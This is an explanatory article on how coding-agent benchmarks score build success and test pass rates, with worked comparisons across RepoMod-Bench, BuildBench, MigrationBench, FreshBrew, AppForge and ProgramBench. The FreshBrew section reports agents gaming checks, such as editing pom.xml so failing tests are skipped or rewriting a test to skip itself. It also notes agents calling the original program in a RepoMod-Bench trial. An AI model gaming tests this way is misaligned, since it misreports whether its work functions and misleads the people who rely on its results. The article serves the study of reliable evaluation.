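# Build success and test pass rate as measures of coding agents: what each records and where they disagree

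## How software written by an agent is graded

Build success and test pass rate measure how well an AI system can produce software. Build success is a yes-or-no record of whether the delivered code builds into a runnable program when the grader runs the stated commands. Test pass rate is the share of functional tests, which check what the program does, that the delivered code passes. Both measures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure that researchers use to compare AI systems. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 in which each task is to write a whole program publish both numbers for the same runs, and the two can differ widely.

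### The agent, the code and the harness

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, writes code, runs terminal commands and reads their output until it ends the session or runs out of time. The software that carries out these actions for the model is called the scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds, as is OpenCode, which is open source and works with either company's models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list leaderboard entries in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 58.0% of a set of command-line tasks in one scaffold and 79.8% in another.

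The agent hands over a repository, the directory that holds a project's source code, configuration files, documentation and a list of its dependencies (the outside libraries it needs). In languages such as C, Go or Rust, a build must compile the source code into a program before it can run, and the build command is the line someone types to start the build. Python code needs no compiling, so a Python project's "build" may involve little more than installing it.

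Agents normally work in containers, and their software is normally graded in containers too. Docker's *What is a container?* describes a container as a process that is isolated from the rest of the machine and comes with every file it needs. Containers give each agent in a benchmark the same compilers and library versions, and prevent anything left over from one run from affecting the next.

A functional test runs the finished program on some input and compares the output with the expected output, without examining the code itself. For example, the command-line tool jq extracts values from JSON data, and a functional test can check that it prints 1 when given the data {"a": 1} and the filter .a. Most of the benchmarks discussed here rely on hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works.

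The harness is the program that builds the agent's output, runs the tests and records the scores. Many authors also call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness".

### A running case: RepoMod-Bench

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in February 2026 by six researchers at Modelcode AI, is a fairly simple example of the whole grading procedure. It has agents translate 21 real open-source projects from one programming language to another, with eight languages in all. For example, agents translate jq from C to Go and the website generator Hugo from Go to Rust. The smallest project has 14 lines of code and the largest has 211,000.

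Translation has an advantage as a test task because the original program defines what the translation should do, while people can disagree about the correct result of a request like "write a to-do app". Li and colleagues chose only projects used through a command line or a REST API (a web interface where programs exchange requests and responses over HTTP). These interfaces stay the same when a program is translated into another language, so one suite of 11,616 tests can grade both the original and the translation without changes.

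The tests come from the projects' own test suites. Li and colleagues converted them to a common format and dropped those that depend on internals, such as debugging features or the quirks of one platform. They then required the original program to pass 100% of the remaining tests. The original serves as the reference solution, a known correct implementation that shows the tests and the environment work. This check proves that the original can pass every test, but it doesn't prove that a program in the target language can. Only some projects had an independent version in another language to try the tests on.

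At the start of a run, the agent gets the complete original source code, an empty directory and a prompt with the exact commands for installing dependencies, building and running. The agent may organize the code in any way, but it may not call the original program from the new one. Li and colleagues added this rule after agents did so in a trial.

Li and colleagues define build success as 1 if the code "compiles and initializes successfully using the provided commands" and 0 otherwise. They define pass rate as "the percentage of test cases passed by the built implementation".

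### From submission to score

For the Go version of the jq task, for example, the configuration file specifies `go mod download` to install, `go build -o gojq ./cmd/gojq` to build and `./gojq` to run. The prompt and the harness both use this file, so the agent knows in advance which build command the grader will use.

Grading starts when the agent stops or its four hours run out, and it covers whatever is in the target directory at that point. Other benchmarks have stricter submission rules. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) requires the agent to write a marker file. In 47 of its 306 runs, the agent hit the two-hour limit or quit without writing the file, and those runs scored zero without being tested.

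**Installing dependencies.** The install command fetches the libraries that the new code declares. This step has no metric of its own, and a missing library generally causes the next step, the build, to fail. Benchmarks differ in how much of this work they leave to the agent. RepoMod-Bench containers have network access, so the build can download packages. Zero2Repo containers come with the dependencies already installed, and the harness copies the agent's workspace into a fresh container without a network, so anything the agent installed outside the workspace is lost. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), another translation benchmark, makes the agent responsible for the environment too. The submission must include a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions the grader uses to build a container image.

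To measure build success, the harness runs the build command and records whether it succeeded. In RepoMod-Bench the command is fixed beforehand, but in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) the agent has to write the build script as well as the source code. Zero2Repo's harness skips the build step. The agent must leave the built files in the workspace, and the tests fail if those files are missing.

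A web service must be running and answering requests before the first test can reach it, whereas a command-line tool needs no separate start because every test launches it afresh. A harness that checks startup separately produces another yes-or-no metric, deploy success, which records whether the built program starts and reports that it is ready. RepoMod-Bench is ambiguous about whether build success includes starting. The word "initializes" in its definition suggests that the program must start, but its evaluation protocol describes only running the build command and recording the outcome. A translation that compiles and then crashes on launch would apparently still count as a build success.

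**Running the hidden tests.** The RepoMod-Bench harness copies the tests into the workspace only after the build succeeds, then runs them with a standard test runner such as pytest. The share that passes is the project's test pass rate. The jq project, for example, has 430 tests. If the build fails, the harness runs no tests and the project gets zero, a rule known as a build gate. MirrorCode is a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluation organization METR. For testing, its harness copies the agent's code to a separate sandbox without the original program, so a submission that secretly relies on that program cannot call it.

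The last step in grading combines per-project results into a headline number. RepoMod-Bench uses a macro average, which weights every project equally, so a minimal web service with 6 tests counts as much as a code formatter with 2,024. Projects that fail to build are included in the average as zeros. ProgramBench, Zero2Repo and MirrorCode use a much stricter measure, the full completion rate, which is the share of tasks in which the software passes every required test. The same submissions can therefore score reasonably well on a macro average but very poorly on full completion rate.

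### Why the build became worth recording

A build score was of little use in older coding benchmarks. Gorinova and colleagues sort these benchmarks into two families. One consists of short, self-contained problems with hidden tests, such as HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021. The model writes a single function and the harness calls it with a few inputs, so there is no project to build.

The other family of benchmarks, of which SWE-bench (2023) is the best known, has agents repair existing software. The agent gets a real Python repository as it stood before a bug was fixed, together with the bug report, and writes a patch. The harness applies the patch, then runs the tests that failed because of the bug, which should now pass, and tests that passed before, which should still pass. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined the 500 problems in the human-checked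 version of the benchmark and found that most were small. Annotators had rated 39% of them as fixes of under 15 minutes, and the human solutions to those changed five lines on average. An agent that edits five lines of a mature project starts with its file layout, its dependencies and a working build. It can still break these, but the tests will then fail too, so one number covers both broken builds and failed tests.

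*ICAE-Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmarks for mostly presupposing software that the agent then completes, edits or repairs. Whole-system tasks drop this assumption to varying degrees. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent must produce an entire Python library from one written specification, and the harness runs the original library's tests on the result. According to Yang and colleagues in Zero2Repo, the harness first restores the original packaging files, so the agent is not responsible for the whole build. ProgramBench and Zero2Repo leave the whole build to the agent.

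When an agent starts from an empty directory, graders can no longer assume that the code will build. The agent has to pick libraries, declare them correctly and arrange the files so that the compiler finds them, and one mistake can leave no program to test. A pass rate of zero can therefore mean either that the program runs but gets everything wrong or that there is no program. A separate build score distinguishes these cases. Anthropic's guide summarizes the standard for coding agents as "does the code run and do the tests pass?"

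### The headline result

Li and colleagues evaluated four combinations of scaffold and model on both questions, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both released in late 2025. Each combination attempted each of the 21 projects once.

| Scaffold and model | Build success | Average test pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 43.0% |
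| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0% | 42.0% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 95.2% | 30.4% |

Of the 84 submissions, 83 built. Each agent's build rate covers 21 projects, so one project is worth 4.8 percentage points, and the 95.2% for Codex CLI reflects a single failed build. One project swinging from 0 to 100% would move the average test pass rate by the same amount, so the one-point gap between the two OpenCode rows is not meaningful. Build success exceeds the test pass rate by more than 50 points in every row, which is far too much for one or two unlucky runs to explain.

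Pass rates have risen since. On October 29, 2026, the best model on version 1.0 of Vals AI's translation benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed an average of 69.8% of tests, with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra about two points behind. That version, which Vals AI has since replaced, used different projects from those behind the earlier 48% figure, so the rise to 70% is only a rough indication of progress.

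In early 2026, agents' ports of these 21 systems almost always built, but they passed an average of only 48% of the tests. Build success alone therefore overstates how well agents could port them. The average pass rate doesn't show how much working software they delivered either, because 48% could come from projects that all half work or from a mixture of finished programs and useless ones. In RepoMod-Bench it was closer to the mixture, with an average of 91.3% on the smallest projects and 15.3% on the largest.

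## What build success records

The RepoMod-Bench harness runs one build command per project and records whether it failed. Other harnesses check for an output file, a running program or a service that is ready for requests, and authors may call any of these results a successful build. Two build success rates are comparable only if they count the same kind of result as a success.

### Five events that can count as a build

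A harness could impose up to five requirements on the Go version of jq, each of which makes the test stricter when added to the earlier ones.

The weakest requirement is that the command exits without error. Every command returns an exit code when it finishes, and by convention 0 means success. Checking the exit code takes no knowledge of the project, so it works in any language. But a command can return 0 without building anything. By default, a shell script returns the exit code of its last command, so if the compile step fails and the last line prints a message, the script still returns 0.

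The harness can also check that the build left an output file. For a Go, C or Rust program, this is a binary, a file of machine code. A script that compiled nothing would fail this check. A stricter version looks for specific files. For jq, it would require a binary named gojq, while the weaker version would accept any binary.

Neither file check runs the program, so a fourth requirement is that it starts. Some programs compile but crash on startup, for example because a configuration file is missing. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web back ends, records a successful "environment build" only if the container starts without fatal errors. The strictest requirement applies to services, which must be running and ready for requests. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of migrations between Java frameworks, waits for the application's readiness signal and reports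 this deploy success separately from compilation.

The order holds only if the harness keeps the earlier checks when it adds the later ones. On its own, a check for an output file can pass even if the build command failed.

Papers don't always separate build failures from startup failures. The main text of *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) combines them into one category, "build-or-startup failures", which made up 14.4% of the trials that scored zero. The appendix reports them separately. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the most of both, with build failures in 16.4% of its zero-score trials and startup failures in 5.3%.

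*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (January 2026), a study of code changes that agents submitted on GitHub, uses "build success" more broadly still, to mean that a whole GitHub Actions workflow run succeeded. Such a workflow can compile, test, style-check and publish the code. Claude Code's rate was 78.44% when it changed the workflow configuration and 72.36% when it didn't, but neither number measures how often the code failed to compile.

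### BuildBench: when any binary will do

*Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), also written BuildBench, measured how much the choice of file check matters. Its task is narrower than writing a system. The agent has to compile an existing open-source C or C++ project in a fresh Ubuntu 22.04 container with few packages installed.

The researchers drew 385 projects at random from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars, and human experts tried to build each one. The researchers kept 148 and excluded the rest because they targeted a different operating system, lacked essential source files, contained nothing worth building or had errors that the experts couldn't fix. An earlier benchmark for the same task used 100 well-known projects with more than 8,000 stars on average, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such projects are unusually well documented. The agent CompileAgent had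 built 89% of the projects in the earlier benchmark, but only 50.7% of those in BuildBench under the strict rule described below.

Earlier tools counted a build as complete if at least one binary existed afterwards. This check can pass even when the main program fails to build, for two reasons. First, a C compiler turns each source file into an intermediate binary, then links these binaries into a program. If linking fails, the intermediate binaries stay on the disk. Second, the project may contain vendored code, which is a copy of someone else's library, and that library can build even if the main program doesn't.

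Zhang and colleagues needed to know which files a correct build of each project produces. Twelve graduate students spent about 150 hours labeling the projects, including listing the expected binaries by name. A build is a strict success if every listed file name exists afterwards, and a flexible success if at least one does. The table gives both rates beside the old any-binary rate.

| Build method | Any binary | Flexible success | Strict success |
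|---|---|---|---|
| GHCC (fixed rules, no AI) | 30.2% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 64.9% | 39.9% | 37.2% |
| OSS-Build-Agent, Qwen3 Coder 480B | 84.5% | 61.5% | 57.4% |
| OSS-Build-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 70.9% | 64.1% |
| OSS-Build-Agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with document search | 85.2% | 73.0% | 67.6% |

OSS-Build-Agent, the researchers' own agent, writes shell commands, runs them, reads the errors and tries again. In the last row, it first searches the project's documentation and linked web pages for build instructions.

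The best agent's score falls 17.6 points from the first column to the last. About 12 of those points, or roughly 18 projects, come from builds that produced a binary but none of the expected ones. GHCC loses two thirds of its apparent successes. These drops can't be due to chance, because all three columns score the same builds.

Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Without document search, Qwen3 Coder is slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the any-binary rate but almost 7 points behind on strict success, so the loose check may rank the two models wrongly. But a 7-point gap between single runs could easily be chance, since strict success was 45.6%, 54.7% and 58.8% when Zhang and colleagues ran their agent three times with GPT-4o.

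Even strict success is only a check on file names, and nobody runs the binaries. The agent's prompt forbids `make check` and `make test`, the usual commands for running a C project's tests. The agent got one ten-year-old project to compile by replacing constants in its source code that newer versions of the image library OpenCV no longer have. This was a sensible repair, but the build would have counted as a success even if the edit had broken the program's behavior.

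### Languages without a compile step

Go and Rust compilers reject syntax errors, undefined names and values of the wrong type before they produce a program, so a successful build rules out these mistakes. Python has no such step. It reads a source file when the program loads it, and it finds an undefined name only when it runs the line that uses it. Installing a Python package mostly means copying its files into place and fetching the libraries it declares, so the installation can succeed even when the code cannot run.

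Three of the 21 RepoMod-Bench tasks have Python as the target language. One of them is to translate charcoal-cli, a 15,800-line Git workflow tool, from TypeScript. OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a version with an invalid f-string, Python's notation for inserting values into text. The syntax error stopped the whole program from loading, and the translation passed 1 of 195 tests (0.5%). OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed 99.5% on the same project. Yet Li and colleagues list OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5 at 100% build success, so the version that couldn't load counted as built.

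This shows that, at least for this project, the harness did not require the program to start, a point the benchmark's definition leaves ambiguous. If it had, this translation would have counted as a failed build, and the agent's build rate would be at most 20 of 21, or 95.2%. The published 100% therefore does not mean that all 21 programs started.

The gap would be easy to close. Python's standard library includes `compileall`, which parses every source file in a directory and reports syntax errors. Launching the program once with `--help` would also have exposed this error, along with missing imports that parsing cannot find.

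Some researchers use a project's tests as a substitute for the missing compiler. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that automatically builds existing repositories in nine languages. An earlier system for Python, Repo2Run, counted a build as successful if Python could import all the test functions. Importing a test normally loads the code it uses, so this rule catches many syntax errors and missing libraries, but the Microsoft team considers it "too lax". The team formally defines a successful build as one with an exit code of 0, but in practice its system accepts a build only if most of the project's tests pass, including those for core functions. People who checked 100 accepted builds found that two were incomplete.

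A majority rule, which counts a build as successful if most tests pass, makes sense for existing projects, whose tests mostly passed before the agent started work. If most of them fail in the new container, the container is the likely cause. The rule doesn't suit software that an agent has just written, because the tests may fail when the program itself is wrong. The build rate is then no longer separate from the test pass rate.

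### When the build command runs the tests

In many Java projects, the build result includes the test results by default. Maven, a widely used Java build tool, runs a fixed series of phases up to the one the user names. `mvn compile` only compiles the source code, while `mvn verify` also runs the unit tests, packages the program and runs the integration tests. A single failing test fails the whole build unless the project is set to ignore test failures. A Java developer who reports a successful build may therefore mean only that the code compiles, or that every test passes as well.

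Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, show how far apart these two meanings can be. In this benchmark from Amazon Web Services, agents update Java 8 projects to Java 17. A "minimal migration" succeeds if it meets four conditions:

- `mvn clean verify` succeeds under Java 17.
- The compiled files carry the version number 61, which identifies Java 17.
- The names of the test methods are the same as before.
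- The number of test cases has not fallen.

The version number requirement excludes projects that pass because the compiler still produces code for Java 8. The last two conditions stop an agent from passing by removing failing tests. A "maximal migration" also requires the latest major version of every dependency.

In the 2026 revision, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved minimal migration on 215 of 300 selected projects (71.67%). When Liu and colleagues replaced `verify` with `compile` in the build command, so that tests no longer counted, the total rose to 293 (97.67%). Whether the additional 78 projects count as successes depends on which command is used. A reader who saw each rate reported as "build success" in a different paper might well conclude that one agent was much better than the other.

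Liu and colleagues note that `verify`, the stricter command, amounts to `compile` for lines of code that no test covers. The median project has 8.5 test cases in the selected set and 2 in the full set of 5,102 projects, so for many of these projects, passing `verify` shows little more than that the code compiles.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, October 2025) addresses this by selecting projects with good tests. The benchmark sets nearly the same task, updating 228 projects from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21. Each project's tests had to execute at least half of its lines of code. *FreshBrew* also reports compilation and tests separately. A project must compile with `mvn compile`, then pass all its original tests with `mvn verify`, and its test coverage (the share of lines the tests execute) may fall by at most 5 percentage points. For Java 17, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 79.8%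 of projects through the first stage, 63.2% through the second and 52.3% through all three. Across all models, compilation rates ranged from 51.3% to 79.8% and test rates from 13.7% to 63.2%, so the models differed much more in whether the migrated code worked than in whether it compiled.

The coverage rule exists because the agent can edit `pom.xml`, the project file that contains Maven's instructions. When two tests in the DaisyDiff project failed under Java 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed that file so that Maven skipped them, and the build passed. In another project, GPT-4.1 rewrote a failing test so that it silently skipped itself on newer Java versions. MigrationBench's count of test cases would probably reveal the first change but not the second, because the rewritten test still exists and runs to the end without an error.

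Checking coverage catches some, but not all, of what counting misses. May and colleagues set the 5-point limit on coverage loss after examining 50 migration attempts. Honest changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than 5 points came from an agent gaming the check. Many other cases of gaming lowered coverage by less than 5 points, so the rule misses them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule removed about 25 projects that had built successfully and passed every test.

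### First build and final build

Build rates also depend on how many tries the agent gets. A first build is the result of the agent's first attempt, and a final build is the result after it has read the error messages and made repairs. *OpenHarmony Bench* (August 2026), a benchmark of changes to mobile apps, reports both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's build rate rose from 64.71% on the first build to 100% after at most five rounds of repair.

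BuildBench gives a rough idea of how much error messages help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write all its build commands at once, 37.2% of projects were strict successes. When it ran as an agent that could see what went wrong and try again, without document search, it reached 64.1%. Most of this gain presumably comes from the feedback, although the two setups also used different prompts. Among the three GPT-4o runs, strict success was also lowest in the run with the fewest repair attempts per project (4.8) and highest in the run with the most (8.4). Zhang and colleagues also found agents giving up too early, for example after running a build tool in the wrong directory when the file it needed was one folder down.

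The near-perfect build rates in RepoMod-Bench measure only final builds. The agent knows the grader's build command, and Li and colleagues' prompt tells it to make sure the build succeeds. It can therefore run the grader's build check as often as it likes before time runs out, but it can't run the hidden tests. An agent that keeps fixing compiler errors until none remain will score 100% on builds however many attempts it needed, which probably explains much of the gap between build success and test pass rate.

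The success rate of final builds is the better measure of delivered software, since nobody receives the earlier attempts. The first-build rate matters to someone who uses a model without letting it run code, or who pays for each round of repair. For them, a model that reaches 100% on the first try is more useful than one that needs five rounds to get there.

### How much a yes proves

If the harness checked only the exit code, build success means that the build command finished without reporting an error in that container on that day. For a compiled language, this normally implies that the libraries needed to compile were available and that the compiler accepted the code, which is hard to achieve in a project of 100,000 lines. For Python, it may mean only that the installation finished.

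A successful build doesn't show that the software does any part of its job. A Go file containing only an empty `main` function would count as a successful build of jq. The build command exits with 0 and leaves a binary named gojq that starts and stops without an error, so it meets every requirement above that applies to a command-line tool. Only a functional test would show that it cannot read JSON. When the build command includes tests, a successful build is also evidence about the behavior those tests cover, but only if the agent hasn't switched them off.

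A successful build doesn't guarantee that the code will build on another system or next year. The old project that needed new OpenCV constants was written for Ubuntu 14, and its code no longer compiled on Ubuntu 22.04 without changes. Code written by an agent can stop building in the same way, particularly if it doesn't specify exact versions of the libraries it downloads. For example, a RepoMod-Bench translation that downloads packages during its build could have built in early 2026 and fail today, even if its code hasn't changed.

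## How the test pass rate is calculated and partial functionality is scored

Each functional test either passes or fails, and a benchmark must combine thousands of these results, spread unevenly across its projects, into one percentage. Several formulas are in common use, and they can rank the same agents differently.

### The formulas

Suppose a benchmark has three projects. The agent's code passes all 10 tests in the first project and 45 of the 90 in the second. The third has 100 tests, but the agent's code doesn't build. The pass rates are 100% for the first project, 50% for the second, and 0% for the third because of the build gate.

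| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Build success | projects that built ÷ all projects | 2 ÷ 3 = 66.7% |
| Conditional pass rate | sum of project pass rates ÷ projects that built | (100% + 50%) ÷ 2 = 75% |
| Gated pass rate | sum of project pass rates ÷ all projects | (100% + 50% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 50% |
| Micro average | all tests passed ÷ all tests | 55 ÷ 200 = 27.5% |
| Full completion rate | projects that passed every test ÷ all projects | 1 ÷ 3 = 33.3% |

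The conditional and gated pass rates are both macro averages, whereas the micro average pools the tests from all projects. A paper could truthfully report a test pass rate of 75%, 50% or 27.5% for these three pieces of software, depending on which average it used.

The two macro averages share a numerator. A failed build adds zero to the sum of the pass rates, so they differ only in whether the sum is divided by the projects that built or by all projects. Multiplying and dividing by the number of projects that built gives:

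gated pass rate = build success × conditional pass rate

In the example, 66.7% × 75% = 50%. Codex CLI's result in RepoMod-Bench follows the same rule. Its pass rates on the 21 projects add up to 638.8 percentage points. Dividing by the 20 projects that built gives a conditional pass rate of 31.9%, and multiplying this by the build success rate of 95.2% gives the published 30.4%.

For the micro average, the multiplier is instead the share of all tests that belong to projects that built. In the example this is 100 of 200 tests, and 50% × 55% = 27.5%. A failed build therefore lowers the micro average more if the project has many tests. In RepoMod-Bench, the calculator bc has 1,938 of the 11,616 tests. Failing to build it would lower an agent's micro average by up to 16.7 percentage points but its macro average by at most 4.8.

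Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the formula for the macro version of this product in a paper on ARC, a system that turns long requirement documents into working software. They compared ARC with four other coding tools, all running Gemini 3 Pro, on 101 Android apps. With GitHub Copilot, 85.1% of the apps compiled and those apps passed 36.2% of their tests on average, for a gated pass rate of 30.8%. With Cursor, 59.9% compiled and those passed 41.9% on average, for a gated rate of 25.1%. Copilot therefore ranks above Cursor when every requested app is counted, but below it when only compiled apps are.

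Multiplying the published compile rate by the published conditional rate doesn't always give the published gated rate exactly. For OpenHands, the compile rate of 32.7% times the conditional rate of 23.3% is 7.6%, but the listed gated rate is 8.0%. Each figure is an average over three trials. The gated rate equals the product within each trial, but the average of the three products equals the product of the averages only if the two rates are uncorrelated across trials.

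### When the denominator is wrong or unstated

The 101 Android tasks come from an earlier benchmark, *AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025), whose pass rates are easy to misread. An appendix defines the test pass rate as the mean over "all compiled applications", which makes it conditional on compilation, but the figures in the results table can't have been calculated that way.

The table's test pass rate is almost certainly a gated pass rate, averaged over all 101 apps rather than only those that compiled. On the first attempt, GPT-5-High (GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting) compiled 46 apps (45.54%) and passed every test on 15 (14.85%). Its average over compiled apps would therefore be at least 15 ÷ 46, or 32.6%, even if the other 31 had failed all their tests. The table lists 21.90%, which is possible with all 101 apps in the denominator because the minimum is then 14.9%. Similarly,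 five of GLM-4.5's 25 compiled apps passed every test, so its average over compiled apps would be at least 20%, but the table lists 8.74%.

If it is, dividing by the compile rate recovers the conditional pass rates that the appendix describes.

| Model and attempt | Apps compiled, of 101 | Listed (gated) pass rate | Recalculated conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-High, first attempt | 46 | 21.9% | 48.1% |
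| Claude-4-Opus, first attempt | 81 | 28.5% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5-High, after compiler feedback | 83 | 29.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude-4-Opus, after compiler feedback | 91 | 34.2% | 38.0% |

On the first attempt, the ranking of the two models depends on which apps are counted. Claude-4-Opus leads by almost 7 points when all apps are counted, and GPT-5-High leads by more than 12 points when only compiled apps are counted. A reader who relied on the appendix would take 21.9% as GPT-5-High's test pass rate on compiled apps, but the actual rate is more than twice that.

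GPT-5-High's 48.1% may reflect easier apps rather than better code, because the two models compiled different sets of apps. The lower half of the table supports this explanation. After the models saw their compilation errors and tried again, GPT-5-High's compiled apps rose from 46 to 83 and its gated pass rate rose by 7 points, but its conditional pass rate fell from 48.1% to 35.4%. If the first 46 apps kept their scores, the 37 new ones passed only about 20% of their tests on average, which lowered the conditional pass rate even though the model had delivered more working software.

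A conditional pass rate can therefore be higher because an agent's worst software failed to build. The rate helps diagnose an agent's failures because it separates compile errors from wrong behavior, but it can't be used alone to rank agents whose build rates differ. This problem hardly arises in RepoMod-Bench, where 83 of 84 submissions built and the conditional and gated rates are nearly the same. The choice between macro and micro averages matters much more there.

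### One set of results, several winners

Li and colleagues publish each agent's pass rate on every project, along with each project's number of tests, so readers can apply other formulas to the same 84 submissions. Of the columns below, they publish only the macro average. The other three are new calculations from their per-project figures. The runs date from early 2026 or shortly before.

| Scaffold and model | Macro average | Micro average | Projects with at least 95% of tests passed | Projects with all tests passed |
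|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.2% | 26.9% | 6 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.2 | 43.0% | 29.6% | 7 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| OpenCode, Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.0% | 25.5% | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.2 | 30.4% | 21.6% | 5 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

Claude Code has the highest macro average, and OpenCode with GPT-5.2 has the highest micro average. Codex CLI fully completed the most projects but is last on both averages, almost 18 points behind Claude Code on the macro average.

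The micro averages are lower because the agents passed few tests in the projects that have the most. Uncrustify (a code formatter), bc and lightningcss (a CSS tool) have 49% of all the tests but count for only 14% of the macro average. No agent passed any uncrustify tests. OpenCode with GPT-5.2 passed 25.8% of the bc tests, or about 500, while the other agents passed none. It ranks first by micro average only because of bc, since a zero there would lower its average to 25.3%, below Claude Code's.

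Claude Code leads Codex CLI by 18 points on the macro average, but Codex CLI fully completed one more project. This reversal is due to two medium-sized projects. Codex CLI passed all 196 tests for the line counter tokei and all 647 for a TOML parser, while Claude Code passed 87.2% and 98.5% of them. Those results raise an average almost as much as a full pass would, but add nothing to a count of finished projects. Claude Code completed a small task manager on which Codex CLI scored zero. With only one run per agent, a difference of one project is weak evidence that Codex CLI is better at finishing software. The gap in the macro average is better evidence that Codex CLI's typical result was worse. Codex CLI passed less than 5% of the tests on 11 of the 21 projects.

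Neither average weights the projects in an obviously correct way. In the macro average, a 14-line web service on which all four agents got full marks adds 4.8 points to every agent's score. The micro average weights projects by how many tests their developers wrote, which has little to do with size or difficulty. The query language jmespath has 19,300 lines and 888 tests, while the website generator Hugo has 122,000 lines and 74 tests, so jmespath counts 12 times as much in the micro average. Weighting by lines of source code gives Claude Code about 22% and Codex CLI about 6%. This gap is wider than in the micro average because Codex CLI did well almost only on small and medium projects.

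The macro average seems the better default for whole-system tasks. A person who asks for a program to be ported cares about that program, however many tests it has. The average still needs to be reported with the number of programs the agent finished.

### What a half-working program earns

For a single project, the scoring rule determines how much credit partly working software gets. The rules are easy to compare using OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.5, which produced results across the whole range in RepoMod-Bench.

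| Project | Tests passed | All or nothing | Threshold of 95% | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello-world-api | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| jmespath | 886 of 888 | 0 | 1 | 99.8% |
| gitleaks | 33 of 35 | 0 | 0 | 94.3% |
| jq | 219 of 430 | 0 | 0 | 50.9% |
| uncrustify | 0 of 2,024 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the version of jmespath that failed two tests gets the same score as the version of uncrustify that has none of the tested functionality. With a 95% threshold, jmespath passes, but the secret scanner gitleaks, which also failed two tests, does not, only because its test suite is short. Scoring by the share of tests passed gives all five projects different scores, but jq's half credit doesn't show whether anyone could use it.

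ProgramBench uses the first two rules together, and its results show how much depends on them.

### ProgramBench: all of the tests, or 95% of them

Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench from 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code, and must write source code in any language that behaves the same way. It may run the original program any number of times, but file permissions prevent it from reading the program's machine code, and the container has no internet access.

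An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests. It explored each original program and its source code, recorded what the program did on many inputs and turned these observations into tests. It also measured which lines of the original code the tests executed and wrote more tests for the lines they missed. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task and a range of 224 to 14,645.

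A task counts as "resolved" if the new program passes every test and the run isn't flagged for cheating, and as "almost resolved" if it passes at least 95% of the tests. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues evaluated nine models in the same simple scaffold, with up to six hours per task. No model resolved any task. The share of tasks almost resolved was 3.0% (6 of 200) for Claude Opus 4.7, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other six models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost resolved none.

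A lower threshold would have given a higher success rate. Of the nine models' 1,800 runs, 207 (11.5%) passed at least 75% of the tests, about 14 (0.8%) passed at least 95%, and none passed all of them.

By the time Snorkel AI interviewed the lead author, John Yang, in the week after the release, a GPT model had resolved at least one task, so the scores were no longer all zero. Later that year, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed a score of 7.0% that appears to be the model's ProgramBench result, third among 66 models. That would be 14 of the 200 tasks, presumably resolved in full.

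Yang and colleagues defend the strict rule by arguing that one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw. They also report the share of tests passed, but they consider it meaningful only for comparing models and warn that it doesn't reliably measure how much of the program works.

One objection to the strict rule is that it becomes harder to satisfy as the test suite grows, even if the software is equally good. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test would pass all 224 tests of the shortest suite about 80% of the time, all 770 of a median suite about 46% of the time, and all 14,645 of the longest suite less than once in a million attempts. The true effect is smaller because real tests are not independent, and one bug often causes many tests to fail. Still, a full completion rate from a benchmark with nine tests per task is not comparable with one from a benchmark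 with a median of 770.

The second objection is that a single faulty test can make a task impossible to pass. When OpenAI audited a coding benchmark of about 730 tasks, an automated review flagged 27.4% of them as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. One common fault was an overly strict test, which checks for details that the task description never mentions. On a task with 770 tests, failing one such test lowers the score by 0.13 percentage points under the share rule, but under the all-or-nothing rule even a very capable agent fails the whole task unless it happens to guess the missing details.

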